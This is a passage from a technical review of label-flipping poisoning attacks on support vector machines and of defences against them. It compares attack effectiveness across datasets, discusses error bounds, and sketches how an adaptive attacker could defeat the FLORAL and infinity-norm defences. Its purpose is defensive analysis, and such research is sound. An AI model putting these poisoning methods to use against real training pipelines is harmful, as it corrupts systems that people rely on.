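In 2012, the attacker flipped twice the share of labels and raised the error between 3 and 12 times as much, so the two columns don't match as they would if every flip did the same damage. A threshold like the one in the 101-point example would explain this. There, the correctly labelled points could offset the flipped outlier only up to a certain distance. In the exact results on small citation networks, damage also increased in jumps.

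The two experiments used different data and only one training set for each case, so they can't prove that a threshold exists. But they cast doubt on one explanation in the 2015 paper. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues thought that the attacks barely hurt the linear SVM on the curved border because its clean error was already high (25.5%). In 2012, ALFA raised the error of a linear SVM on a curved border from 23.5% to 48%.

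### Reaching 50% error on ten real datasets

Xiao and colleagues also measured the percentage of labels an attacker has to flip to raise the test error to 50%. The table gives the results for 200 training points, so 10% is 20 flips.

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
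| acoustic | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| connect-4 | 40.1% | 24.4% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| gisette | 47.0% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 28.4% | 17.8% |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9% | 21.5% | 20.8% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
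| seismic | 40.7% | 28.3% | 28.7% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| satimage | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Average | 41.6% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 26.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

Nearest-first, which starts with the points closest to the boundary, required mislabeling 70.8% of the training set on average with a linear kernel and 62.9% with an RBF kernel. It needs this many flips because it leaves the farthest points until last, and their correct labels hold the boundary in place.

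With an RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every dataset at all three training-set sizes. Xiao and colleagues write that this was also true with a linear kernel, but that is inconsistent with their results. In the 30 linear comparisons (ten datasets at three sizes), furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA in 12 and tied in two. It needed fewer at every size on a9a, connect-4 and letter. Against linear SVMs, furthest-first, which only trains one SVM and sorts the scores, worked about as well as ALFA's search.

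On dna with 100 or 200 training points, random flips reached 50% test error with fewer labels than either of them. The version of dna in the 2015 experiments had 124 features. With that many features and so few points, a linear SVM can fit almost any labels, and the points tend to lie at similar distances from the boundary. Ranking them by distance may then help the attacker very little.

The target of 50% error also makes some datasets look more fragile than they are. On covtype with 100 training points and an RBF kernel, ALFA needed 1.4 flips on average, and random flipping needed only 2.5. An SVM that two or three random flips can reduce to guessing was already performing poorly. In the plots of test error for covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1 under the RBF kernel, the error axis starts at 35%, so the clean SVMs apparently misclassified at least 35% of the test points, and the attacker had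 to add at most 15 percentage points to reach the target.

ALFA probably added more test error per flip on dna than on ijcnn1, even though it needed more flips on dna to reach 50% error. With 200 training points, it needed about 34 flips on dna and 17 on ijcnn1. On ijcnn1, error rose by 15 percentage points, which is at most 0.9 points per flip. The error axis for dna starts at 0, which suggests that the clean error there was below 10%. If so, each flip on dna added about 1.2 points or more.

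Chance may also lower some of the averages. If Xiao and colleagues recorded the first time each run reached 50% error, an SVM whose error fluctuated around 45% would sometimes reach 50% early just because of the particular labels flipped.

Error per flipped label is hard to interpret once test error exceeds 50%, because an operator who notices can reverse the SVM's predictions and bring the error below 50%. With large budgets, furthest-first pushed the RBF SVM's error past 50% on a9a, connect-4 and letter, while ALFA tended to hold it at about 50%. Furthest-first therefore caused more error per flip in these cases, but its error is the kind an operator can reverse.

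### Kernel and training-set size

These are the average shares of labels needed for 50% error over the ten datasets:

| Kernel and attack | 100 training points | 200 training points | 300 training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random | 39.6% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Linear, furthest-first | 29.7% | 27.5% | 26.6% |
| Linear, ALFA | 29.5% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| RBF, random | 17.5% | 26.9% | 31.9% |
| RBF, furthest-first | 11.4% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
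| RBF, ALFA | 8.0% | 11.0% | 12.6% |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that SVMs with an RBF kernel are easier to damage. They attribute this to points being spread more sparsely in the kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space, so that one flip moves the boundary more. But some of the gap probably comes from using C = 1 everywhere, since the RBF SVMs may have been bad classifiers at that value. On ijcnn1, the error axis starts at 20% for the linear kernel and at 35% for the RBF kernel, so the RBF SVM seems to have started much closer to 50% error.

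The straight-border data from 2015 give a fairer comparison of the two kernels, because both had a clean error of 2.25%. ALFA, alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters all did more damage under the RBF kernel, though the difference for correlated clusters was less than 2 points. On the real datasets, after tuning C and γ, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that their attacks behaved similarly with both kernels. An RBF kernel can make an SVM more fragile, but the 2012 table overstates the effect.

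Under an RBF kernel, the number of flips needed rises faster than the size of the training set. ALFA needed 8 flips on average with 100 training points, 22 with 200 and 38 with 300. Under a linear kernel, the average share of labels that must be flipped falls only slightly, and Xiao and colleagues call it "roughly stable". But ALFA's share fell from 32.2% to 22.3% on satimage and from 25.4% to 17.6% on ijcnn1. These training sets are too small and too close in size to predict what happens with 10,000 points.

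### Tuned SVMs on five real datasets

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned the SVMs for each real dataset, then flipped up to 20% of the labels. They report that at 20%, the four optimising attacks raised the error to almost 50%, while the error from furthest-first, nearest-first and random flips hardly reached 30%. They published these results as curves without a table of values, so the damage per flip can only be estimated roughly. Since 20% of 500 labels is 100 flips, each flip added on average less than 0.5 percentage points of error in the optimising attacks and less than about 0.3 in the other three.

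The reported results also differed between datasets. Correlated clusters was especially effective on dna and seismic, where it raised the error of an RBF SVM to almost 50%. On acoustic and ijcnn1, ALFA and alfa-tilt achieved similar results with far less computing. The thousands of trainings that correlated clusters requires therefore helped on some datasets and were unnecessary on others, and the attacker would have to run several attacks to find out which.

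The linear results for dna are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In 2012, ALFA had to flip 44.2% of 200 labels to bring a linear SVM to 50% error. If the 2015 summary holds for dna as well, flipping 20% of the labels brought a tuned linear SVM to nearly 50% error. Tuning had reduced C from 1 to 0.0078. With such a small C, correctly labelled points can do little to offset flipped ones, as in the example with the outlier at 90. If that is the cause, the value of C that worked best on clean data also made the SVM more vulnerable to the attack.

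### Furthest-first under an RBF kernel

The two papers' results differ most for furthest-first. In the 2012 paper, 20 furthest-first flips on the straight-border data raised an RBF SVM's error from 3.2% to 26.5%. In the 2015 paper, 20 such flips raised it from 2.25% to 2.375%, which is one extra mistake among 800 test points.

The number of correctly labelled points can explain the difference between the 2012 and 2015 results, since C was 1 in both experiments. Each point's α is capped at 1, so 20 flipped points have the same maximum total weight in both, but that weight was set against 80 correctly labelled points in 2012 and 180 in 2015. A threshold somewhere between 10% and 20% of labels flipped would fit both results.

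Kernel width may also matter. With a small γ, the similarity between points fades slowly and an RBF SVM behaves much like a linear one, so the furthest points lie together at the outer edges of the classes and pull in a common direction. With a large γ, the scores level off inside each class, and the highest-scoring points are scattered. Xiao and colleagues do not report the γ they used in 2012. If they used LIBSVM's default, one divided by the number of features, it was 0.5 for these two-feature data, the same as in 2015. But the effect of γ depends on how spread out the points are, and the two papers used different data. Rerunning the attack on one dataset and changing one setting at a time could show which settings matter.

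On real data the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Four datasets appear in both papers:

| Dataset | Furthest-first flips for 50% error, 2012, 100 points | The same, 300 points | Tuned C in 2015 | Tuned γ in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 4.1% | 13.7% | 8 | 0.062 |
| dna | 20.8% | 32.6% | 1 | 0.0078 |
| ijcnn1 | 4.2% | 20.4% | 64 | 0.12 |
| seismic | 6.4% | 16.4% | 8 | 0.25 |

In the 2012 results, the share of labels that had to be flipped rose with every increase in training data. If it kept rising up to 500 points, flipping 20% would not be enough on ijcnn1, and perhaps not on seismic. It was already too little on dna at 300 points. So the weak result in 2015 is roughly what we would expect from 2012 for two or three of the four datasets. The larger C on the other three probably made furthest-first even weaker, because it lets an SVM bend tightly around a flipped point without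 changing its predictions elsewhere.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* argues that soft-margin SVMs tolerate outliers, so an attacker would do more damage by flipping support vectors (points with α above 0) than by flipping the points furthest from the boundary. Some of the 2015 results support this. Nearest-first, which mostly flips support vectors, raised the RBF SVMs' error to about 6%, while furthest-first left it below 3%. The 2012 results contradict it, since nearest-first caused less error than random flipping on all ten real datasets with either kernel.

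### What theory says about the damage

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues quote theoretical lower bounds on the test error of η/(1 − η) for random label noise and 2η for adversarial noise, where η is the fraction of wrong labels. With 10% of labels flipped, these bounds are 11% and 20%, far more error than random flips caused in their experiments.

The bound given for random noise is misattributed. Kearns and Li proved it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* for a stronger kind of corruption, in which an adversary replaces whole examples with anything he likes. Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose two rules disagree about a single input, which makes up a share ε of all inputs. Clean examples of it arrive at the rate (1 − η)ε, and the adversary, who controls a share η of the examples, inserts the same input with the opposite label. When η = (1 − η)ε, the learner sees both labels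 equally often and cannot tell which rule is true. Any fixed answer is then wrong for one of the rules, with an error of ε = η/(1 − η).

Random label flips don't create this tie. As long as η is below ½, the true label stays in the majority, and a learner with enough data can recover it. Kearns and Li point out that some learners tolerate random label noise at rates close to ½. They also found that, for many kinds of rule, a learner that sees only positive or only negative examples faces the same kind of limit even under random label noise. SVMs train on both classes, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

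*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies an adversary who sees the whole sample and then replaces a fraction of it with examples of his choice. The 2η bound for this adversary also holds when he may change only labels, according to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026). The argument is similar. Suppose two rules disagree only on one input, which has probability 2η, and the adversary flips half of its labels. The learner again sees a tie, so any fixed answer has an error of 2η under one of the two rules.

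This requires an input that appears many times, which Blanc calls a heavy point. With 10% of labels flipped, copies of one email would have to make up 20% of the mail. Datasets of mostly distinct points have no heavy points. Blanc also shows that a randomized classifier can reduce the error under label-only noise to about η, and that without heavy points it is easy to convert such a classifier into an ordinary one with similar error. Even then, some damage is unavoidable in the worst case, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a floor on the error when learning against adversaries.

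All of these floors are for the worst possible learning problem. An attack on a particular dataset can cause less error, so the 2.375% after furthest-first flips in 2015 does not contradict them.

The number 2η is more useful as an upper bound on the error of a different learner, one that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the tainted labels. Suppose that there is plenty of data and that some available rule is perfect on clean data. The perfect rule disagrees with a fraction η of the tainted labels, and the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that, so the two rules disagree with each other on at most about 2η of the inputs. Flipping labels therefore adds at most about 2 percentage points to this learner's test error for each 1% of labels flipped.

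An SVM has no such protection, because it minimises the hinge loss and not the number of mistakes. In the example with 101 points, flipping the label of one far outlier, about 1% of the labels, made a linear SVM put every input in the negative class and raised error by roughly 50 points. In the experiments on artificial data, the highest rate was 1.9 points per 1% of labels flipped, from the correlated-clusters attack on the curved border with an RBF kernel. Measured attacks on these well-separated classes have therefore done about as much damage as theory allows against a much more careful learner. It is unclear whether this is because SVMs are more robust on ordinary data than the outlier example suggests, or because the attacks miss the best flips.

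### Larger training sets

No comparison of ALFA with the 2015 attacks uses more than 500 training points. Zhao, An and colleagues attacked a linear SVM trained on 10,000 points, but measured its accuracy only on those same points.

Khan and Abusaqer trained a linear SVM on 8,000 images in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, presented in March 2026. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which each have ten classes. They picked the labels to flip uniformly at random and replaced each with a random wrong label, so their results are only a baseline for attacks that choose which labels to flip.

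| Dataset | Labels flipped | Accuracy | Accuracy lost, in points | Points lost for each 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 84.0% | | |
| MNIST | 5% | 81.3% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| MNIST | 10% | 80.5% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 20% | 79.1% | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 76.7% | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 71.5% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 70.1% | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 70.7% | 6.0 | 0.3 |

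On MNIST, the 400 flips at the 5% level each added about 0.007 points of test error, compared with 0.16 for random flips on the straight-border data in 2015. Nearly all of that difference disappears when we measure error per 1% of labels flipped, which gives 0.6 and 0.3 points. Here the damage per 1% falls as the attacker flips more labels, whereas it rises for ALFA on artificial data. Random errors spread over ten classes partly cancel, and the first flips seem to do most of the harm. The slight drop in error at 20% on Fashion-MNIST is within the noise of a single random seed and 2,000 test images.

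The damage also depended heavily on the classifier. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.8 points on either dataset. The linear SVM had the lowest clean accuracy of the three classifiers tested, and a better-tuned SVM might have lost less.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested a modified version of ALFA on the Enron email dataset. Instead of changing existing labels, the attacker adds mislabelled examples from the test set to the training data. Adding 3% of such examples raised the test error by about 2 percentage points, or about 0.7 points for each 1% added. Attacks that also altered the features of the added examples raised it by 15 to 20 points at the same budget. The paper concludes that changing only labels gives an attacker little power by comparison.

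The numbers fit that conclusion, but the defender in this test used a filter that discards training points far from the centre of their labelled class. Many of the points ALFA tends to flip lie deep inside the opposite class, so such a filter removes them. Without it, ALFA might have done more damage. Still, the attack that also changed features did seven to ten times as much damage, so an attacker who can change both features and labels would probably still do so.

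## Do SVMs built to resist label noise withstand chosen flips?

A defender can keep every label and change how the SVM learns so that no single label has much influence. Researchers have tested three such changes against chosen flips: a correction to the kernel matrix, a different penalty on the dual coefficients, and training on simulated flips.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker was adaptive, meaning that the attacker chose the flips to target the modified SVM. If researchers reuse flips chosen to target an ordinary SVM, a good result may only mean that the defence works against those particular flips.

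### The 2011 kernel correction

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assumed that each label flips independently with the same probability μ. The dual objective contains the labels only in the products zᵢ zⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Such a product keeps its sign if neither label flips or if both do, and changes sign if exactly one flips, which has probability 2μ(1 − μ). On average, the product shrinks by the factor

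1 − 4μ(1 − μ).

The factor is 0.64 for μ = 0.1 and 0.25 for μ = 0.25. The diagonal terms stay the same, because a label times itself is always 1. The defender trains an ordinary SVM on the corrected matrix. Writing s for μ(1 − μ), the dual objective is now

½ (1 − 4s) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ zᵢ zⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 2s Σᵢ αᵢ² K(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ αᵢ.

The middle term is new, and it penalizes concentrating weight on a few points. Under an RBF kernel, where K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is 1, a total α of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares if it is all on one point, but only 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. More points also become support vectors. Suppose a point's neighbours alone give it a margin of 1.2. In an ordinary SVM it is a reserve vector, with α = 0. At μ = 0.1 the neighbours' contribution shrinks to 0.77, below the required 1, so the point needs a positive α of its own.

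The correction can stop an attack completely. In the 101-point example, flipping the label of the outlier at 200 made a linear SVM with C = 1 classify every input as negative. With μ = 0.01, roughly the true share of wrong labels, the corrected SVM gives the outlier an α of 0.13 instead of 0.50, and the boundary stays at 0.

This works because the outlier has a very long feature vector. In the corrected SVM, a point's α equals its hinge loss divided by 4s K(xᵢ, xᵢ), up to the limit C. For the outlier, K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is 40,000, so even a loss of about 200 produces a small α. Under an RBF kernel, the divisor is at most 1. With μ = 0.1 and C = 1, any point with a loss above 0.36 still gets the maximum α. A flipped point deep inside the other class will usually have a much larger loss.

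Chosen flips also break the independence assumption. If an attacker flips a group of neighbouring labels, the product of any two labels in the group does not change, so the flipped points reinforce one another. The correction, however, averages over cases in which most of a flipped point's neighbours are correctly labelled.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov reported that the correction made SVMs more robust to manipulated labels. A year later, Xiao and colleagues adapted ALFA to the corrected SVM and concluded that it resists random flips but "still greatly suffers from ALFA". This is the only clearly adaptive test of the three defences, but they describe it in two sentences and give no error rates, datasets, flip budget or value of μ. Their conclusion is plausible because the corrected SVM is an ordinary SVM with a different kernel matrix, which ALFA can use in its retraining step. But we can't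 tell whether the correction forced the attacker to flip more labels.

### The infinity-norm SVM

In their 2017 paper, Demontis and colleagues changed the penalty. Their classifier has the score g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, and training minimises

maxᵢ |αᵢ| + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ g(xᵢ)).

The first term, the infinity norm of α, replaces ½ wᵀw. It depends only on the largest coefficient, so raising any other coefficient up to that size doesn't increase it, and training tends to give many points coefficients of equal size. In the clean four-point example, an ordinary SVM gives α = ½ to the points at −1 and 1 and α = 0 to the outer two. The infinity-norm SVM reaches the same boundary with coefficients of size 1/6 on all four.

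The coefficients can also have either sign. In an ordinary SVM, a point with a flipped label can only push scores towards the wrong class. Here the label affects only the loss, so a mislabelled point can still push scores towards the right class.

Demontis and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that penalising the weights with a particular norm is equivalent to training against the worst bounded noise in the features. The infinity norm corresponds to noise that may be concentrated in a few places, and an attacker with a small budget also changes only a few labels. But flipping a label isn't a small change in the features, so the theorem guarantees nothing about flips.

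If the attacker flips the label at 2 in the four-point example, or the label of the outlier at 200 in the 101-point example, the infinity-norm SVM puts every input in the negative class for any value of C. The constant score −1 has the lowest total hinge loss of any linear score and can be written with every α equal to zero, so a penalty on α cannot rule it out. The kernel correction helps in the 101-point example because it also changes the loss.

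On artificial data, however, the infinity-norm SVM did much better than the alternatives. Demontis and colleagues drew 60 training points and 40 test points from two overlapping round clusters and flipped 18 training labels (30%) with alfa-tilt, the attack that picks flips by how far they rotate the boundary.

| Classifier | Error, clean labels | Error after 18 flips | Damage per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
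| Ordinary SVM | 3% | 60% | 3.2 |
| Kernel-corrected SVM | 5% | 48% | 2.4 |
| Least-squares SVM | 3% | 38% | 1.9 |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3% | 15% | 0.7 |

The errors in the last column range from 24 to 6 mistakes on 40 test points, all from a single draw of the data. The test set was also unusually easy, since even the best possible boundary for these clusters would misclassify about 8% of points on average.

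The comparison probably underestimates how well the kernel correction can work. Demontis and colleagues set μ(1 − μ) to 0.1, which suits a flip rate of about 11%, while the attacker flipped 30%. They also used C = 0.01 for the infinity-norm and least-squares SVMs and C = 1 for the other two. Equal values would not have been fair either, because C doesn't mean the same thing in each objective, but one setting can't show how much of the gain comes from the infinity norm and how much from stronger regularisation.

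They also tested six small public datasets, with four values of C from 0.001 to 100 and five random splits. They report that the infinity-norm SVM was more secure on all six, though the best C varied between datasets. At low values of C, the infinity-norm and least-squares SVMs did best. The results appear only as curves. In these tests, they set μ(1 − μ) to 0.5 for one version of the kernel correction, which is impossible because the product never exceeds 0.25. If they meant μ = 0.5, the correction would have removed every off-diagonal term, so the results for that version are little evidence of how a sensibly tuned correction would perform.

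Their largest test used about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files, described by how often they call each of 736 JavaScript functions. The infinity-norm SVM again had the highest accuracy under alfa-tilt.

This SVM showed no measured loss of clean accuracy on the artificial data. Its main drawback is that prediction takes more computation, because it needs nearly all its training points, whereas an ordinary SVM can discard its reserve vectors. With 60% of the PDF files used for training, that could mean about 10,000 kernel evaluations for each new file. Demontis and colleagues say the new objective, a linear programme, makes training simpler, but they give no timings.

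They assumed an attacker who knows the SVM's exact coefficients. They don't say whether he recomputed his flips for each modified classifier or planned them once against the ordinary SVM. If he planned them once, the 15% measures how badly those flips transfer, and a better set of 18 flips may well exist.

### Training against simulated flips

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* borrows an idea from defences against altered inputs, in which the learner practises on attacks during training. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach call their method FLORAL. It is a game between a learner, who moves first by announcing the current α values, and a simulated attacker, who responds by flipping labels. Each round has four steps:

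1. The simulated attacker finds the B training points with the largest α.
2. He picks k of them at random and flips their labels, always starting from the labels the defender originally received. In the experiments, B was 2k.
3. The learner takes one small step on the SVM's dual objective with these labels z, which adds η(1 − zᵢ Σⱼ αⱼ zⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)) to each αᵢ, where η is the step size.
4. The learner restores the SVM's constraints by subtracting τzᵢ from each αᵢ and clipping the result to between 0 and C. The number τ is chosen so that Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ = 0.

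The learner never finishes training on any one set of flips. Training took 500 rounds on the artificial Moon data, with 500 training points.

The simulated attacker targets points with large α because they determine the boundary. A label that a real attacker has flipped often belongs to an error vector, with α = C, so the simulated attacker is likely to flip it back for that round. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach found that this restored 25% to 35% of the wrong labels in Moon. However, their settings for k went up to 25% of the training set, and flipping a random 25% of all labels would also restore about a quarter of the wrong ones, while corrupting about a quarter of the correct ones.

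They prove that the game converges to an equilibrium if training starts close enough to it and the step size is small. The proof assumes no ties among the α values that matter for choosing flips. In a soft-margin SVM with many wrong labels, more than k points may well have α = C, and then the assumption fails. The theorem also does not cover test error at the equilibrium.

Their experiments include ALFA, alfa-tilt, the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues, and flips of the points furthest from a linear boundary. The table gives test accuracy on Moon at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with C = 10 and an RBF kernel.

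| How the flips were chosen | Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Kernel-corrected SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| Furthest from a linear boundary | 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 90.7% |
| ALFA | 10% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| alfa-tilt | 10% | 88.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Paudice and colleagues' attack | 10% | 91.8% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Furthest from a linear boundary | 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 76.8% |
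| ALFA | 25% | 75.0% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| alfa-tilt | 25% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 82.4% |
| Paudice and colleagues' attack | 25% | 82.2% | 85.3% | 90.3% |

With 25% of labels flipped, FLORAL beat both other SVMs under every attack. Its lead over the ordinary SVM was 10 points under alfa-tilt but only 1.3 under ALFA. With 10% flipped, the 2011 correction did slightly better than FLORAL in three of the four cases. The experimenters helped the correction by setting μ to the true share of flipped labels, which a real defender wouldn't know. On clean data, the correction lost almost 3 points, while FLORAL lost almost none.

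The tables also list each method's highest accuracy during training. For FLORAL under alfa-tilt with 25% of labels flipped, this is 89.3% instead of 82.4%. But a defender would need clean test labels to know when to stop training, and someone with plenty of clean labels could train on those instead. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach tried several values of k for the main Moon comparison and reported the best one. Larger values of B hurt accuracy when the labels were clean and helped when many were wrong, so a defender has to guess the size of the attack here too.

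On images of the digits 1 and 7 with 25% of labels flipped, FLORAL was 83.0% accurate and the ordinary SVM 74.1%. That test favours FLORAL because the experimenters chose the flips with the same large-α rule that FLORAL trains against. When the flips came from a different rule, alfa-tilt, FLORAL kept a similar advantage, with 78.8% accuracy against 71.3%.

On the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL was 86.4% accurate on RoBERTa's features, only half a percentage point more than the ordinary SVM in the transfer test. Nearly all of its gain over RoBERTa itself therefore came from using an SVM.

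### What an adaptive attacker could do

FLORAL's training includes an attacker that sees the model in every round, but the flips in the table come from separate attacks and were fixed before that training began. The experimenters chose the furthest-point and film-review flips using other models, and they describe ALFA as an attack on the original classifier, not on FLORAL. They acknowledge that defences may fail against some attacks because they are not adaptive, and that FLORAL's performance may vary with the attack.

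The 2017 and 2025 papers both argue that a defender shouldn't rely on secrecy. By that standard, a test should use an attacker who knows that the victim uses an infinity-norm SVM or FLORAL and chooses flips accordingly.

Choosing flips to defeat FLORAL would take little computation at this scale. One training run on Moon multiplies a 500-by-500 matrix by a vector 500 times. That is about 125 million multiplications, which take a fraction of a second. Within minutes, an attacker could generate 100 candidate sets of flips as in alfa-tilt, run FLORAL five times on each to average out its random choices, and keep the most damaging set.

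An attacker could also exploit FLORAL's rule of picking points with large α. If he flips the labels of a compact group of points, those in the middle of the group will probably fit the tainted boundary and end up with α near 0. FLORAL's simulated attacker would then rarely pick them, so their wrong labels would stay in place. It is still unknown whether such flips would do more damage to FLORAL than ALFA's do, but a small experiment could test this.

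An attacker can use ALFA against the infinity-norm SVM with only a small change. This SVM still minimises a hinge loss plus a penalty, so the attacker can replace ordinary retraining with that SVM's linear programme and sort the points by gain as before. The least-squares SVM's scores are linear in the labels, so the attacker can calculate the exact effect of any flip.

Spreading α evenly can also make an attack easier to plan. In the small-C SVMs that Mohgaonkar and colleagues studied, every α equals C, and sorting is enough to plan an attack on one prediction. The kernel correction makes this true for larger values of C. With 300 training points and an RBF kernel, μ = 0.25 raises the limit on C from about 0.003 to about 0.013. The attacker then knows exactly how much influence each label has, although that influence is limited.

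Apart from chance differences between training runs, the accuracies above are upper limits on what these SVMs would keep against an adaptive attacker, who can always try the reused flips too. A lower limit would require a certificate. The kernel-corrected SVM is the easiest of the three to certify because Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact method works with any kernel matrix, as long as the SVM has no constant term b and the training set is small.
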